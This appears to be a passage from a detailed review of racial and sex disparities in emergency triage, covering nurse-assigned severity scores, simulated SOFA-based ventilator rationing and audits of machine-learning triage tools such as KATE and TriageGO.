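The researchers then compared how much work physicians did, using work relative value units, a billing measure of effort and complexity. The measure goes up when, for example, a physician orders a CT scan or intravenous narcotics. For chest pain, the average was 3.55 units for white patients, 4.13 for Hispanic patients and 4.32 for Black patients. Among chest-pain patients at level 3, the averages were 3.04, 3.77 and 3.90, respectively, so physicians did on average 28 percent more work for Black patients than for white patients with the same complaint and score.

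If the extra work reflects need, the Black and Hispanic patients at level 3 were sicker or more complicated than the white patients at that level, and some of them probably belonged at level 2. But this combination of results could have other causes.

A physician who can't take a full history because of a language barrier may order more tests to be safe. Chest-pain patients whose main language was not English averaged 4.38 units, compared with 3.70 for the rest. Language could explain part of the result for Hispanic patients, about half of whom had a main language other than English, but it can't explain much of the result for Black patients, 89 percent of whom had English as their main language. The units also rise when physicians document a visit more thoroughly.

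A more serious problem is that the study compared simple averages across all seven hospitals. Suppose an academic hospital puts 20 percent of its chest-pain patients at level 2 and averages 4.5 units of work, while a community hospital puts 40 percent at level 2 and averages 3.0 units. If 80 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A go to the academic hospital, then 24 percent of group B is at level 2, and the group averages 4.2 units. For group A, the figures are 36 percent and 3.3 units. Group B gets less urgent scores and more work from physicians, even though each hospital treats the two groups identically. Repeating the analysis within each hospital would show how much of the difference between groups comes from which hospitals they went to.

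White patients were also older, with a median age of 56, compared with 41 for Black patients and 35 for Hispanic patients. Limiting the comparison to patients under 50 halved the gap in average level between Black and white patients who had fallen, from 0.20 to 0.10, but hardly changed the gap for chest pain, which went from 0.07 to 0.06. An older person who falls is more likely to have a serious injury, so some of the difference in scores for falls was probably appropriate.

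The same team didn't find this combination in its earlier study. In 2022, Joseph and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic patients at Beth Israel Deaconess got less urgent scores and also less work from physicians. For chest pain, physician work averaged 3.56 units for white patients and 3.35 for Black patients.

Coggan and colleagues, who used data from the same hospital and some of the same years, found something similar in admissions. After adjustment for triage score, other illnesses and vital signs throughout the stay, the odds of admission were 26 percent lower for Black patients and 32 percent lower for Hispanic patients than for white patients. If nurses had undertriaged Black patients, we would expect physicians to have admitted a larger share of them than of white patients at both level 2 and level 3. The Black patients at level 3 would include some who belonged at level 2,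 and those at level 2 would have had to look sicker than white patients to be placed there.

Either the Black patients at each level were less ill than the white patients, in which case nurses may have scored them correctly, or physicians as well as nurses underestimated how ill they were. The records from Beth Israel Deaconess aren't enough to tell which is true. The results from Mass General Brigham are easier to explain by undertriage, because it is hard to see why physicians would do 28 percent more for patients who were less ill.

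### Where nurses have the most discretion

If the gap comes from how nurses judge patients' accounts, it should be largest when nurses have little other information. Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues tested this in *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (2023), using 297,355 adult visits to an academic hospital from 2016 to 2019. Nurses at the hospital did not yet use the ESI and instead sent each patient to a low-, middle- or high-acuity area.

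| Complaint | Black patients' odds of going to the high-acuity area, compared with white patients' (95% confidence interval) | Hispanic patients' odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 0.77 (0.67–0.88) | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| Shortness of breath | 0.79 (0.68–0.92) | 0.84 (0.72–0.99) |
| Any pain | 0.83 (0.75–0.92) | 0.89 (0.82–0.97) |
| Fever | 1.08 (0.85–1.37) | 1.00 (0.77–1.30) |
| Low blood pressure | 0.99 (0.70–1.41) | 0.99 (0.76–1.29) |
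| Altered mental status | 1.06 (0.44–2.54) | 1.07 (0.46–2.51) |

A protocol sent every patient with a stroke alert or major heart attack to the high-acuity area, so there was no gap to measure. Gaps appeared only for complaints that patients describe themselves. However, the other groups are smaller, and their confidence intervals are wide enough to include gaps like those for chest pain among Hispanic patients. The contrast is clearer for Black patients.

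Peitzman and colleagues also looked at the roughly 52,000 visits that ended in the high-acuity area. Black patients in this group had 47 percent higher odds than white patients of having started in a less urgent area, and Hispanic patients had 27 percent higher odds. Staff had evidently changed their minds about these patients, which is good evidence of undertriage, although some patients may have become sicker while they waited.

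Romero Milà and colleagues (2026) studied nurses' discretion within the ESI in about 1.4 million visits. They wrote the ESI rules as a computer program that assigned each visit a level based on its recorded data, then compared matched patients' odds of getting level 2 from the nurse. The gaps in these odds were largest among patients the program assigned to level 3.

A nurse who moves such a patient up to level 2 usually does so at their own discretion, based on the patient's story, the pain or one abnormal vital sign. The first nurse used this discretion to put Ruth at level 2.

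Triage scores depend heavily on which nurse assigns them. Vigil, Alcock and colleagues (2015), in *Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Severity Index Scores*, studied 359,642 visits to 22 Veterans Affairs emergency departments, in which 774 nurses scored patients with inflammatory or musculoskeletal conditions. Because most nurses scored many patients and some patients came many times, the researchers could separate the effects of nurses and patients. Differences between nurses accounted for 21 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between patients for 13 percent. The nurses' age, sex and years of experience explained almost none of the variation. Some of the variation among nurses may be due to differences among their hospitals.

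Before adjustment, nurses put 54 percent of Black veterans' visits at level 4 or 5, compared with 45 percent of white veterans' visits. After adjustment for age, heart rate, breathing rate, pain and the nurse, the gaps were small, with Black men's scores 0.08 of a level less urgent than white men's and Black women's 0.03 of a level less urgent than white women's.

### Severity that nobody recorded

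The record leaves out the most of what nurses know in the cases where they have the most discretion. Both the nurse and the analyst can see a patient's temperature. With chest pain, the nurse also sees whether the patient is gray, sweating or chatting on the phone, and may write none of it down. We would therefore expect a gap concentrated in discretionary upgrades if nurses were biased, but also if the groups differed in severity in ways the record misses.

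Suppose such a difference came from a single warning sign that nurses notice but never record, and that the sign raises the chance of an urgent level from 30 to 90 percent. For 37 percent of white patients and 31 percent of matched Black patients to be rated urgent, about 12 percent of the white patients and 2 percent of the Black patients would need to have the sign. A sixfold or sevenfold difference seems unlikely between patients with the same complaint and similar vital signs. But several weaker signs could together have the same effect, and the gap left to explain is smaller if age accounts for part of it.

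An experiment can avoid hidden differences in severity by giving the patients being compared the same illness. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), a conference abstract, describes four filmed triage cases, each performed by a white, a Black and a Hispanic actor. The researchers showed each nurse a randomly chosen version of each case and compared the nurse's score with the correct level from the ESI handbook.

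The 191 nurses undertriaged 18 percent of the cases with white actors, 22 percent with Black actors and 24 percent with Hispanic actors, but these differences were not statistically significant before adjustment. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 68 percent higher for Hispanic actors than for white actors, with a confidence interval (0.2 to 182 percent higher) that barely excluded zero. The odds were 53 percent higher for Black actors than for white actors, but the interval included zero.

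This is weak evidence of bias because the sample is small. Only 24 percent of the invited nurses responded, and those who suspected that the survey was about race may have been more careful than usual. There were also only a dozen films, so an actor's manner could matter as much as the actor's race. Still, the result points in the same direction as the hospital records, and it is hard to attribute to white patients being sicker. A larger version, with many actors for each case, would be more useful than another analysis of old records.

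### Adjusting away part of the gap

Adding more variables does not always make a comparison fairer. If group membership affects one of the variables through the triage process itself, adjusting for that variable removes part of the effect the auditor is looking for.

The recorded complaint is an example. The second nurse in Ruth's case might write "indigestion" where the first writes "chest pain." An analyst who matches on complaint will compare Ruth with other patients recorded as having indigestion, and her level will look normal. If nurses recorded women's heart symptoms as indigestion more often than men's, this comparison would hide the problem. But leaving the complaint out would mean comparing patients with chest pain to patients with sprains, which is worse. An analyst could instead use the patient's own words, if the hospital recorded them before the nurse interpreted them.

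*Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system* (Boley, Sidebottom and colleagues, 2022) studied a hospital in St. Paul, Minnesota, where the triage nurse assigned an ESI level and then immediately decided whether to send the patient to a fast-track area. The study used exact matching, which compares only patients who are identical on every chosen item: in this case sex, age band, type of complaint, type of insurance, time of arrival, and whether any vital sign was abnormal.

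The researchers matched 5,151 visits by Black patients with 7,179 by white patients. Nurses sent 22.6 percent of the Black patients to the fast track, compared with 18.5 percent of the white patients, and assigned ESI levels 1 to 3 to 59.8 percent of the Black patients and 67.0 percent of the white patients. The researchers did not adjust the main fast-track comparison for ESI level, because the same nurse makes both decisions at the same time and any bias would affect both.

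The article's figures show how much that choice mattered. At levels 4 and 5, nurses sent 51 percent of both Black and white patients to the fast track. At the more urgent levels, they sent 3.4 percent of Black patients and 2.5 percent of white patients. With the same mix of levels in both groups, the overall gap would have been less than 1 percentage point instead of 4. An audit that adjusted for ESI level would therefore have found almost no gap, because most of it came from differences in the levels the two groups were assigned.

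Despite their less urgent scores, Black patients got a bed 3.5 minutes sooner on average, and about 19 minutes sooner if they had chest pain, probably because fast-track beds were free. But physician assistants or nurse practitioners usually treated fast-track patients, while physicians usually treated those in the main department. Almost all the patients at the more urgent levels were at level 3, so the difference in scores was mainly between levels 3 and 4. The choice between those two levels depends on the tests and treatments the nurse expects a patient to receive, so if physicians order fewer tests for Black patients, a nurse who predicts this accurately will give them less urgent levels.

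Exact matching can also make the sample less representative. Boley and colleagues dropped 1,162 of the 6,313 eligible visits by Black patients because no white patient matched them. The dropped patients were older and more often male. In the matched sample, 70 percent of the patients were women and the average age was 37, so the results may not apply to older Black men.

In one study of children, the gap in admissions between Black and white patients shrank as analysts adjusted for more variables. Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, in *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, analyzed 339,400 visits to a Boston children's hospital from 2019 to 2024. Before adjustment, the odds of admission for Black children were 0.44 times those for white children. Adjusting for insurance, neighborhood, distance from the hospital, medical history and other facts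 about the child raised the ratio to 0.56. Also adjusting for details of the visit, including the complaint, vital signs and triage level, raised it to 0.77.

Much of that change is appropriate, since the children differed in how ill they were and why they came. But the triage levels were themselves unequal. In a separate comparison that used only information available at triage, Black children had 30 percent lower odds of getting level 2. The final ratio of 0.77 compares what physicians did with children who had the same triage level, so it leaves out any effect that triage had on admission. A parent would probably care about the whole visit, including triage.

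Peitzman and colleagues adjusted for whether the hospital admitted the patient, which is decided well after triage. If being sent to a less urgent area makes admission less likely, or if physicians admit Black patients less often than other equally ill patients, this adjustment would hide part of a real gap. Their estimates for Black and Hispanic patients may therefore be too small.

### Men and women

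In the adult data from Beth Israel Deaconess, men had 16 percent higher odds than similar women of getting level 1 or 2. *Patient sex, racial and ethnic disparities in emergency department triage* (Patel, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found a difference in the same direction in 186,840 visits to three hospitals in the southeastern United States (one academic, one urban and one rural). The study compared each combination of race and sex with white men. White women were less likely than white men to get level 1 or 2, though about equally likely to get level 4 or 5. At all three hospitals, women who were Hispanic or not white were generally the least likely to get an urgent level.

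Patel and colleagues adjusted for the department's average wait and tested whether the gaps changed with it. They found no significant change, which is some evidence against the idea that bias appears mainly when nurses are under pressure.

Sax and colleagues, by contrast, found that women had a 19 percent lower adjusted risk of undertriage than men. The two results are compatible if women are less often critically ill than men with the same complaint and vital signs, so that nurses are right to assign them urgent levels less often, or if undertreatment of seriously ill women hid some undertriage from the audit. Neither study's design can rule out either explanation.

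In *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, Hindiyeh, Kurd and colleagues (2026) compared waiting times for triage rather than triage scores, and found no meaningful difference between men and women. In 30,447 adult visits to a hospital in Jerusalem, women waited an average of 10.9 minutes to see the triage nurse and men 10.3 minutes. The difference is statistically significant because the sample is large, but 36 seconds is unlikely to affect anyone's care. Nurses saw about 99 percent of both groups within an hour.

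This wait comes before the nurse has assessed the patient, so a misjudged symptom is unlikely to affect it. The study had no data on patients' complaints, and its figures for triage levels are unusable because the article gives the share of women at levels 4 and 5 as 5.6 percent in one place and 92.7 percent in another. The result is reassuring about the wait before triage at one hospital, but it doesn't show whether a nurse there would have put Ruth at level 2 or level 3.

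### Why the two kinds of audit disagree about Hispanic patients

For Black adults, most matched comparisons and the largest outcome-based audit point the same way. For Hispanic adults they don't.

| Study | Where | Measure, compared with white patients | Black patients | Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coggan and colleagues (adults) | One Boston hospital | Odds of level 1 or 2 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
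| Peitzman and colleagues | One academic hospital | Odds of going to the high-acuity area | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Joseph and colleagues (2023) | Seven northeastern hospitals | Share at level 2 (27.2% for white patients) | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Vigil and colleagues | 22 Veterans Affairs departments | Difference in average level, men only | 0.08 less urgent | 0.01 less urgent |
| Sax and colleagues | 21 Kaiser Permanente departments | Adjusted risk of undertriage | 1.18 | 1.01 |

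The simplest explanation is that Hispanic patients in the matched studies were less ill than their records suggested, and that nurses noticed. Nurses would then have given them less urgent levels without making more mistakes.

But the disagreement could also come from how the outcome-based audit defines an error. Under Sax's rules, a patient who uses two types of resource and has no critical event is correctly scored at either level 2 or level 3. Suppose groups A and B each have 970 such patients and 30 others who have a critical event some hours after arriving. In each group, nurses put 20 of the 30 at level 2. Of the 970, they put 380 at level 2 in group A and 280 in group B. The audit finds ten undertriaged patients in each group and therefore no gap, but a matched comparison finds that group B's odds of getting level 2 are 0.64 times group A's.

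Both results are correct. The 100 additional patients in group B who got level 3 had no critical event, so the audit doesn't count them, but they may have waited much longer for a bed while their chest pain was unexplained. This probably matters a lot, because only about one in nine of the patients at levels 1 and 2 in Sax's data had a critical event. Most decisions between levels 2 and 3 therefore involve patients for whom either level would pass the audit.

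Hoffmann and colleagues' study of children in a mental-health crisis fits this explanation. Its stricter rules for level 3 pick up many more disagreements between levels 2 and 3. Hispanic children had 46 percent higher odds of undertriage than white children, a much larger gap than the 4 percent higher risk found using Sax's rules. The children and hospitals also differed between the studies, so the definition may not fully explain the larger gap.

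Location and language may also contribute. The largest gaps for Hispanic adults come from Boston hospitals or a network based there, and some of these studies cover the same hospital in overlapping years, so their results aren't independent. The gap nearly disappears in the Veterans Affairs data, where Vigil and colleagues point out that every patient knew enough English to serve in the armed forces and had equal access to care. Sax's team adjusted for both language and hospital, while Joseph and colleagues adjusted for neither in their main comparison. But Sax's team also found a slightly lower risk of undertriage among patients whose main language wasn't English, so if a language barrier contributes to the gaps in Boston, it must affect triage differently at Kaiser Permanente.

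Comparing matched patients in the Kaiser Permanente records could resolve much of this disagreement. If Hispanic patients there had lower odds of being assigned level 2 than matched white patients, despite equal undertriage under Sax's rules, the disagreement would come from how an error is defined. If the odds were the same, differences between the hospitals would explain it.

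## Simulated rationing of ventilators and intensive-care beds

Researchers can test a written triage rule before anyone relies on it by applying it to past patients' records and working out who would have gone without care. They have done this repeatedly with crisis standards of care, the plans that US states and hospitals wrote for emergencies in which ventilators or intensive-care beds run out. Many of these plans rank patients by an organ-failure score, and the largest audits found that this score overestimates Black patients' risk of death, which would lower their priority under such a plan.

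### Why the sickest can come last

The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) allows rationing only if critical care capacity is overwhelmed, or soon will be, despite every effort to expand it and transfer patients elsewhere. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found public guidance on allocating ventilators in only 26 states, and those states' rules differed widely.

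Ordinary triage puts the sickest patients first because the others can safely wait. When ventilators run out, a patient who misses out may never get one, and a ventilator used for someone who dies anyway might have saved someone else. What matters is

benefit = P(survives with a ventilator) − P(survives without one).

If everyone who goes without a ventilator dies, the last term is zero, and ranking patients by predicted survival is the same as ranking them by benefit. That assumption is roughly right for people who can't breathe unaided. It is less reliable for intensive-care beds, because some patients would survive on an ordinary ward, and they may be the ones with the best predicted survival.

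This reversal also changes whom an error hurts. If TriageGO overestimated a patient's risk of death, it would tend to move her up the emergency department's queue, whereas the same overestimate in ventilator rationing would move her down the list.

### How the SOFA score works

Most plans predict survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six measures: oxygen in the blood, blood pressure, bilirubin (for the liver), platelets (for clotting), creatinine (for the kidneys), and consciousness. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher score means worse organ failure. Researchers usually take the worst recent reading for each measure and give a missing test 0 points.

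The plans then group the scores into tiers. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared three influential versions. Pennsylvania's gives top priority to patients with scores below 6, New York's to those below 8, and Maryland's to those below 9.

Suppose two patients have equally severe pneumonia, which gives each of them 4 points. One also has long-standing kidney disease, which adds 3 points even when it is no worse than usual. Her total of 7 takes her out of Pennsylvania's top tier. In Miller's data, 20.4 percent of Black patients' stays and 11.9 percent of white patients' stays involved a history of kidney disease. Creatinine also tends to be higher in Black patients than in white patients whose kidneys work equally well.

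Some plans count kidney disease twice. The University of California's plan adds 2 points for patients on dialysis, on top of their SOFA points, according to *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

### Three audits of the rules

In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) studied 113,158 Black and white patients admitted to 27 hospitals with sepsis or acute respiratory failure. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. It was also a fairly weak predictor, ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived about 68 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a score based on more laboratory tests.

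The researchers then simulated a popular crisis plan and used observed deaths to judge who belonged in the top tier. The plan wrongly kept 9.4 percent of all Black patients out of that tier. The abstract also gives a figure of 81.6 percent, which is easy to misread. It is the share of Black patients in the lower tiers who didn't belong there, according to a summary from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute. Together, the two figures imply that the plan put only about 12 percent of Black patients in the lower tiers.

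Miller and colleagues applied the Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland tiers to 111,885 stays in US intensive-care units in 2014 and 2015. The median score was 4 for both Black and white patients, so an audit comparing only medians would have found no difference. But in Pennsylvania's top tier, 2.7 percent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 percent of white patients.

To count the Black patients whom the rules would wrongly place in a lower priority tier, the researchers raised the cut-off for Black patients by 2 points, the amount needed to give both races equal adjusted odds of death among everyone eligible for care. In a mild shortage, when only Pennsylvania's lowest tier would go without care, this change would restore care in 379 Black patients' stays. These make up 2.3 percent of all Black patients' stays, but more than half of the 669 in which Black patients would have been refused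 care. In a severe shortage, with enough resources for the top tier only, the change would restore care in 2,601 stays, or 15.6 percent.

The second figure is probably too high, because the method equalizes average risk among eligible patients, not risk at the cut-off. The 2,601 stays are those in which Black patients scored 6 or 7, and the article's counts imply that 9.4 percent of these patients died. Among white patients, 11.1 percent of those with scores of 6 or 7 died, as did 16.6 percent of those with a score of 8. Before adjustment for hospital, the racial gap in mortality near the cut-off is therefore equivalent to about half a SOFA point, not 2. Obermeyer's team avoided this problem by comparing patients just above and below the cut-off.

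*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 498 adults whom staff scored during a real emergency, in intensive care at six Boston hospitals in April and May 2020. The Massachusetts system converted SOFA scores into 1 to 4 points and added 2 or 4 more for patients with serious underlying illness or, later, a short life expectancy. Patients with a total of 6 to 8 had the lowest priority. The hospitals never had to use the scores to ration care because they found enough beds and ventilators.

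Of the 79 Black patients, 12 (15.2 percent) were in the lowest-priority group, compared with 8.1 percent of everyone else. With so few patients, the difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers found no clear mismatch between scores and deaths in either race. Among Black patients, 26.6 percent died, compared with 20.8 percent of white patients. Black patients were also more than twice as likely as white patients to have COVID-19. The Boston scores may therefore have been accurate and still have put a larger share of Black patients in the lowest-priority group, because a larger share of them arrived severely ill.

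Riviello and colleagues also simulated a shortage among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators. If only the highest-priority group had received a ventilator, 140 people would not have received one. Of the Black patients, 43.9 percent survived but would have died under this rule, compared with 28.6 percent of the other patients.

### What a simulation can and cannot test

If a hospital rationed ventilators, nobody could tell how many of the patients it refused would have survived on one. In these simulations, every patient had received intensive care, so researchers know who survived with it. This partly solves the problem of missing outcomes that makes urgency so hard to measure, and researchers can test several rules on the same patients before a hospital refuses anyone.

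*Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021) simulated rationing among 998 ventilated patients in the Chicago area. A computer repeatedly drew two patients, gave the only ventilator to the one with higher priority, and assumed that the other died. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method for 3,707 admissions in Rochester, New York, about a third of them with COVID-19. The table compares four allocation rules when there are enough ventilators for half the patients.

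| Rule | Survival in Chicago, all patients | Survival in Chicago, Black patients | Survival in Rochester, all patients | Share given a ventilator in Rochester, Black and white patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 31.1% | About average | 36.3% | 50.1% and 50.0% |
| New York's SOFA tiers | 32.9% | 29% | 37.6% | 50.4% and 50.0% |
| Maryland's SOFA tiers, with a penalty for severe illness | 33.5% | 29% | 37.1% | 50.8% and 50.0% |
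| Youngest first | 34.7% | About average | 39.2% | 59.8% and 46.6% |

A hospital can't assume that a national finding about the SOFA rules describes its own patients. The rules put Black patients at a disadvantage in Chicago, where their average score was well above white patients' (9.2 and 7.5), but not in Rochester, where it was slightly below (3.5 and 3.7). The Rochester team suspects that sicker Black patients may have gone to the area's other hospital system. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) also found no significant link between race and priority at two hospitals. Miller and colleagues object that equal priority is not enough, since patients with the same priority may have different chances of survival.

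Most simulations model each decision only once, but under many plans staff reassess patients every few days and take ventilators away from those who aren't improving. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) included this step in *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, which replayed the spring 2020 surge at one hospital system day by day, with rationing starting once 250 ventilators were in use. Over 15 days, about 164 of 674 patients would have been denied a ventilator under the guideline, and about 94 percent of those 164 were already on one.

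The guideline is meant to save the most lives, but in the simulation it appeared to do the opposite. Of the patients who lost or never got a ventilator, 44.4 percent had survived in reality, compared with 34.8 percent of those who received a reallocated one. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. One likely cause was that the guideline chose at random among patients in its lowest tier, many of whom were recovering slowly. When the researchers divided that tier by current SOFA score, the actual survival rate of patients who lost or never got a ventilator fell to 25.3 percent. They found no sign that the guideline worsened racial disparities, but race was missing from the records of about a third of the patients.

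Missing tests also caused a problem, because counting them as normal made very sick people look healthy. Almost a third of the patients in the top tier at intubation lacked at least three of the six SOFA measures. Only 20 percent of these patients survived, about the same as in the lowest tier.

The simulations also show only what a rule would do if staff followed it exactly. In practice, physicians might dispute a score, and families might choose to stop treatment once they understood the shortage. Some patients denied a ventilator would survive, though Bhavani's results held when the team assumed that 10 percent did. Hospitals seem to have used these rules very rarely. Walsh and colleagues mention one case of ventilator rationing in New York City in spring 2020.

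### Proposed repairs

**Removing or capping creatinine.** Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA without creatinine was less miscalibrated by race, and Colorado modified its score in 2021 to address the same concern. The objection is that sudden kidney failure is a real sign of danger, so a score that ignores it will waste some ventilators. Capping creatinine points for patients with known chronic kidney disease would meet much of this objection, because new kidney failure in other patients would still count. The cap would not help people with undiagnosed kidney disease.

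SOFA also ignores age, which is a separate problem from its use of creatinine. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a study of 7,660 patients, found that an extra decade of age raised the risk of death by the same amount as an extra 2.6 SOFA points. Adding age to the score made it more accurate for Black, Hispanic and white patients, though disparities remained. In Miller's data, Black patients were almost eight years younger than white patients on average, so ignoring age probably explains part of the gap. Some of the gap remained after adjustment for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

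Using age alone would be much harsher on older patients. In Chicago, 24 percent of patients aged 80 or over survived under the lottery, but only 2.6 percent did when the youngest patients had priority. A combined score would at least let a fairly healthy 80-year-old rank above a 60-year-old whose organs were failing.

A more accurate score would not remove a gap like the one in Boston, where Black patients may really have been sicker. One version of the Pittsburgh plan therefore accounts for social disadvantage by taking a point off the priority score of patients from deprived neighborhoods, which moves them up the list. Another proposal is to reserve some ventilators for patients from these neighborhoods and rank patients only within each reserve.

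Critics can reply that this sends some ventilators to people less likely to survive, and that a neighborhood is a crude guide to one person's circumstances. The Boston data support the second point. Patients from socially vulnerable areas did not have significantly worse priority scores than others, so an adjustment by area might have missed much of the racial gap. Defenders can answer that the reserve is meant to address a possibly greater need for intensive care in disadvantaged communities rather than to correct the score. A rule that compares patients only once they reach the hospital would miss this. That is a reasonable argument for a reserve, but a hospital should first simulate how many more patients would die under it.

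**A lottery** gives every patient the same chance and uses no score that could be biased. The usual objection is that lotteries save fewer lives, as they did in the Chicago and Rochester simulations. In Boston, when 30 patients had to go without a ventilator, the simulated lottery led to 23 additional deaths, compared with 8 under the priority score. In the more severe shortage, the lottery led to 88 and the score to 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

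Supporters of a lottery can reply that using SOFA reduces equality but raises survival very little. In the Chicago simulation, a rule based on perfect predictions of survival would have raised survival from 31 percent under the lottery to about 43 percent. New York's SOFA tiers achieved about a seventh of that gain, raising survival to 33 percent, and left Black patients worse off than the lottery did.

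But equal results can also harm the group they are meant to protect. New York's tiers were close to a lottery in Rochester, because 86 percent of patients had SOFA scores below 8, which put them in the same tier, and the rule breaks ties at random. The tiers saved 16 more lives than a pure lottery per 1,000 Black patients and 14 more per 1,000 white patients, which is nearly equal. Ranking patients by their exact SOFA score saved 41 and 12 more than the lottery, respectively. A Rochester hospital that chose the tiers over exact scores for their equality would have lost 25 more Black patients per 1,000 and saved about one more white patient per 1,000.

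## Learned triage tools tested on past records and in working hospitals

Researchers can test a triage model on past patients, much as the ventilator simulations tested a written rule. They run the model on visits that were not in its training data, compare the triage levels it assigns with a reference standard, and count the errors in each patient group. This kind of test is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk. But it leaves out the nurse, who in a working hospital sees the model's recommendation and may reject it, so even a good result can't show that patients get better or fairer care.

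Auditors need to count errors separately for each triage level as well as each patient group. The German model that Roller and colleagues tested recognized 88 percent of the patients over 85 who belonged in the most urgent category, slightly more than the 86 percent for all ages. In the next category down, it recognized only 44 percent of these older patients, compared with 53 percent of all patients. Checking only the top category would have missed this second gap. The researchers gave no margins of error, so the second gap could partly be chance.

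A replay can also compare two versions of a model. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained two admission models on the public Boston emergency records, one with race as an input and one without, then compared their predictions for each racial group. This design shows how much including recorded race changes a prediction. Even if the two models agree, race may still influence both through other inputs.

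### KATE and the claim that it reduces bias

KATE, a triage tool from the company Mednition, is an early case in which a test on past records led to a claim about fairness. In *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020) describe it as the first model, to their knowledge, trained on ESI levels to predict ESI levels. Earlier tools predicted outcomes such as admission.

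Nurses' scores contain errors, so the developers corrected some of them before training the final model. They started with 166,175 visits to two urban hospitals in 2015 and 2016 and kept the 147,052 with enough information. Clinicians then reviewed 19,652 visits where the model's level differed from the nurse's, and changed the nurse's level in 59 percent of them. The developers trained KATE on both the corrected and uncorrected scores, with inputs that included vital signs, medical history and terms that a program extracted from the nurses' notes.

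For the test, three clinicians independently scored a random sample of 800 visits, using only the information recorded at triage. They discussed their disagreements, consulting the ESI handbook, and discarded 71 visits that had inadequate notes or that they couldn't agree on. KATE did much better than the nurses on the remaining 729.

| Result | KATE | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level, all patients | 75.9% | 59.8% |
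| Undertriaged | 9.7% | 19.8% |
| Overtriaged | 14.4% | 20.4% |
| Correct level, the 145 patients who belonged at level 2 | 80.0% | 41.4% |
| Correct level, adults | 78.5% | 61.6% |
| Correct level, children | 67.1% | 53.9% |

Ivanov and colleagues write in their abstract that KATE "may mitigate the racial and social biases" that affect triage, and they omit the "may" in their conclusion. They compared errors by hospital, triage level and between adults and children, but not by race or sex. They argue that KATE is less biased because it did not use ethnicity, socioeconomic status or location as inputs, and because crowding and time pressure do not affect it. However, it did use sex, as well as social history and where the patient had come from, which can carry information about income.

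The records included sex, so a comparison of KATE's accuracy for men and women was possible, but it would have been imprecise. If half of the 145 level-2 patients were women and KATE triaged 80 percent of each sex correctly, the measured gap could be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction. A racial group that made up a tenth of the sample would have had about 15 patients at level 2, too few to say much about KATE's accuracy for that group.

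A larger test of the same kind would still miss some bias, because the clinicians worked from what the nurse had written. If the nurse recorded Ruth's chest pressure as indigestion, the clinicians might have agreed on level 3, and the study would have counted the same answer from KATE as correct. The 71 discarded visits are another weakness, because a group whose notes are often incomplete would lose more of its difficult cases. The study's clinicians both corrected the training data and set the test answers, so KATE's accuracy partly measures agreement with those particular clinicians. Mednition funded the work, and all but one of the authors were its employees or contractors.

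Later work gives some reason for caution. Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a language model on nurses' scores, and it reproduced a small difference by sex, though experts had not corrected those scores. UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts began piloting KATE in February 2023 and later extended it to seven emergency departments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals*. Its managers wanted help with crowding, and TechTarget reports that they liked KATE partly because nurses needed no extra training. No published study appears to have compared KATE's errors by race, so the claim from 2020 is still a hypothesis.

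### When a missing diagnosis looks like good health

TriageGO, the Johns Hopkins tool, uses the list of active medical problems in a patient's record. If diabetes is not on the list, the model receives a zero for it, whether the patient doesn't have it or hasn't been diagnosed. The ventilator rules had a similar flaw, since they counted missing tests as normal. Such flaws are common in risk models. *Potential source of bias in AI models* cites a 2017 study in which 49 of 107 risk tools built on electronic records did not account for missing data.

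If one group's records have more gaps than another's, a model will tend to underestimate that group's risk. Teeple, Smith and colleagues, in *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, tested this with a model patterned on TriageGO, using 61,782 visits by Black and white adults to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 2016 and 2017. They ran the model twice on each test visit, first with the problem list as it stood at triage, then with the list as it stood at the end of the visit or hospital stay, after staff had added what they learned.

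The table shows the share of patients with each outcome whom the model failed to flag. The cut-off was a predicted risk of 20 percent for admission and 10 percent for the other two outcomes.

| Outcome | Black patients, list at triage | Black patients, later list | White patients, list at triage | White patients, later list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 41.7% | 27.3% | 38.5% | 22.6% |
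| Intensive care or death | 66.9% | 58.1% | 70.1% | 57.6% |
| Emergency procedure | 87.6% | 80.5% | 95.8% | 91.3% |

Fuller lists of diagnoses reduced the misses by similar amounts for Black and white patients. They also caused more false alarms, especially among white patients. The false-alarm rate for admission rose from 26.4 to 31.6 percent for white patients and from 19.9 to 22.6 percent for Black patients. Teeple and colleagues conclude that missing diagnoses are unlikely to cause large racial differences in this model's performance.

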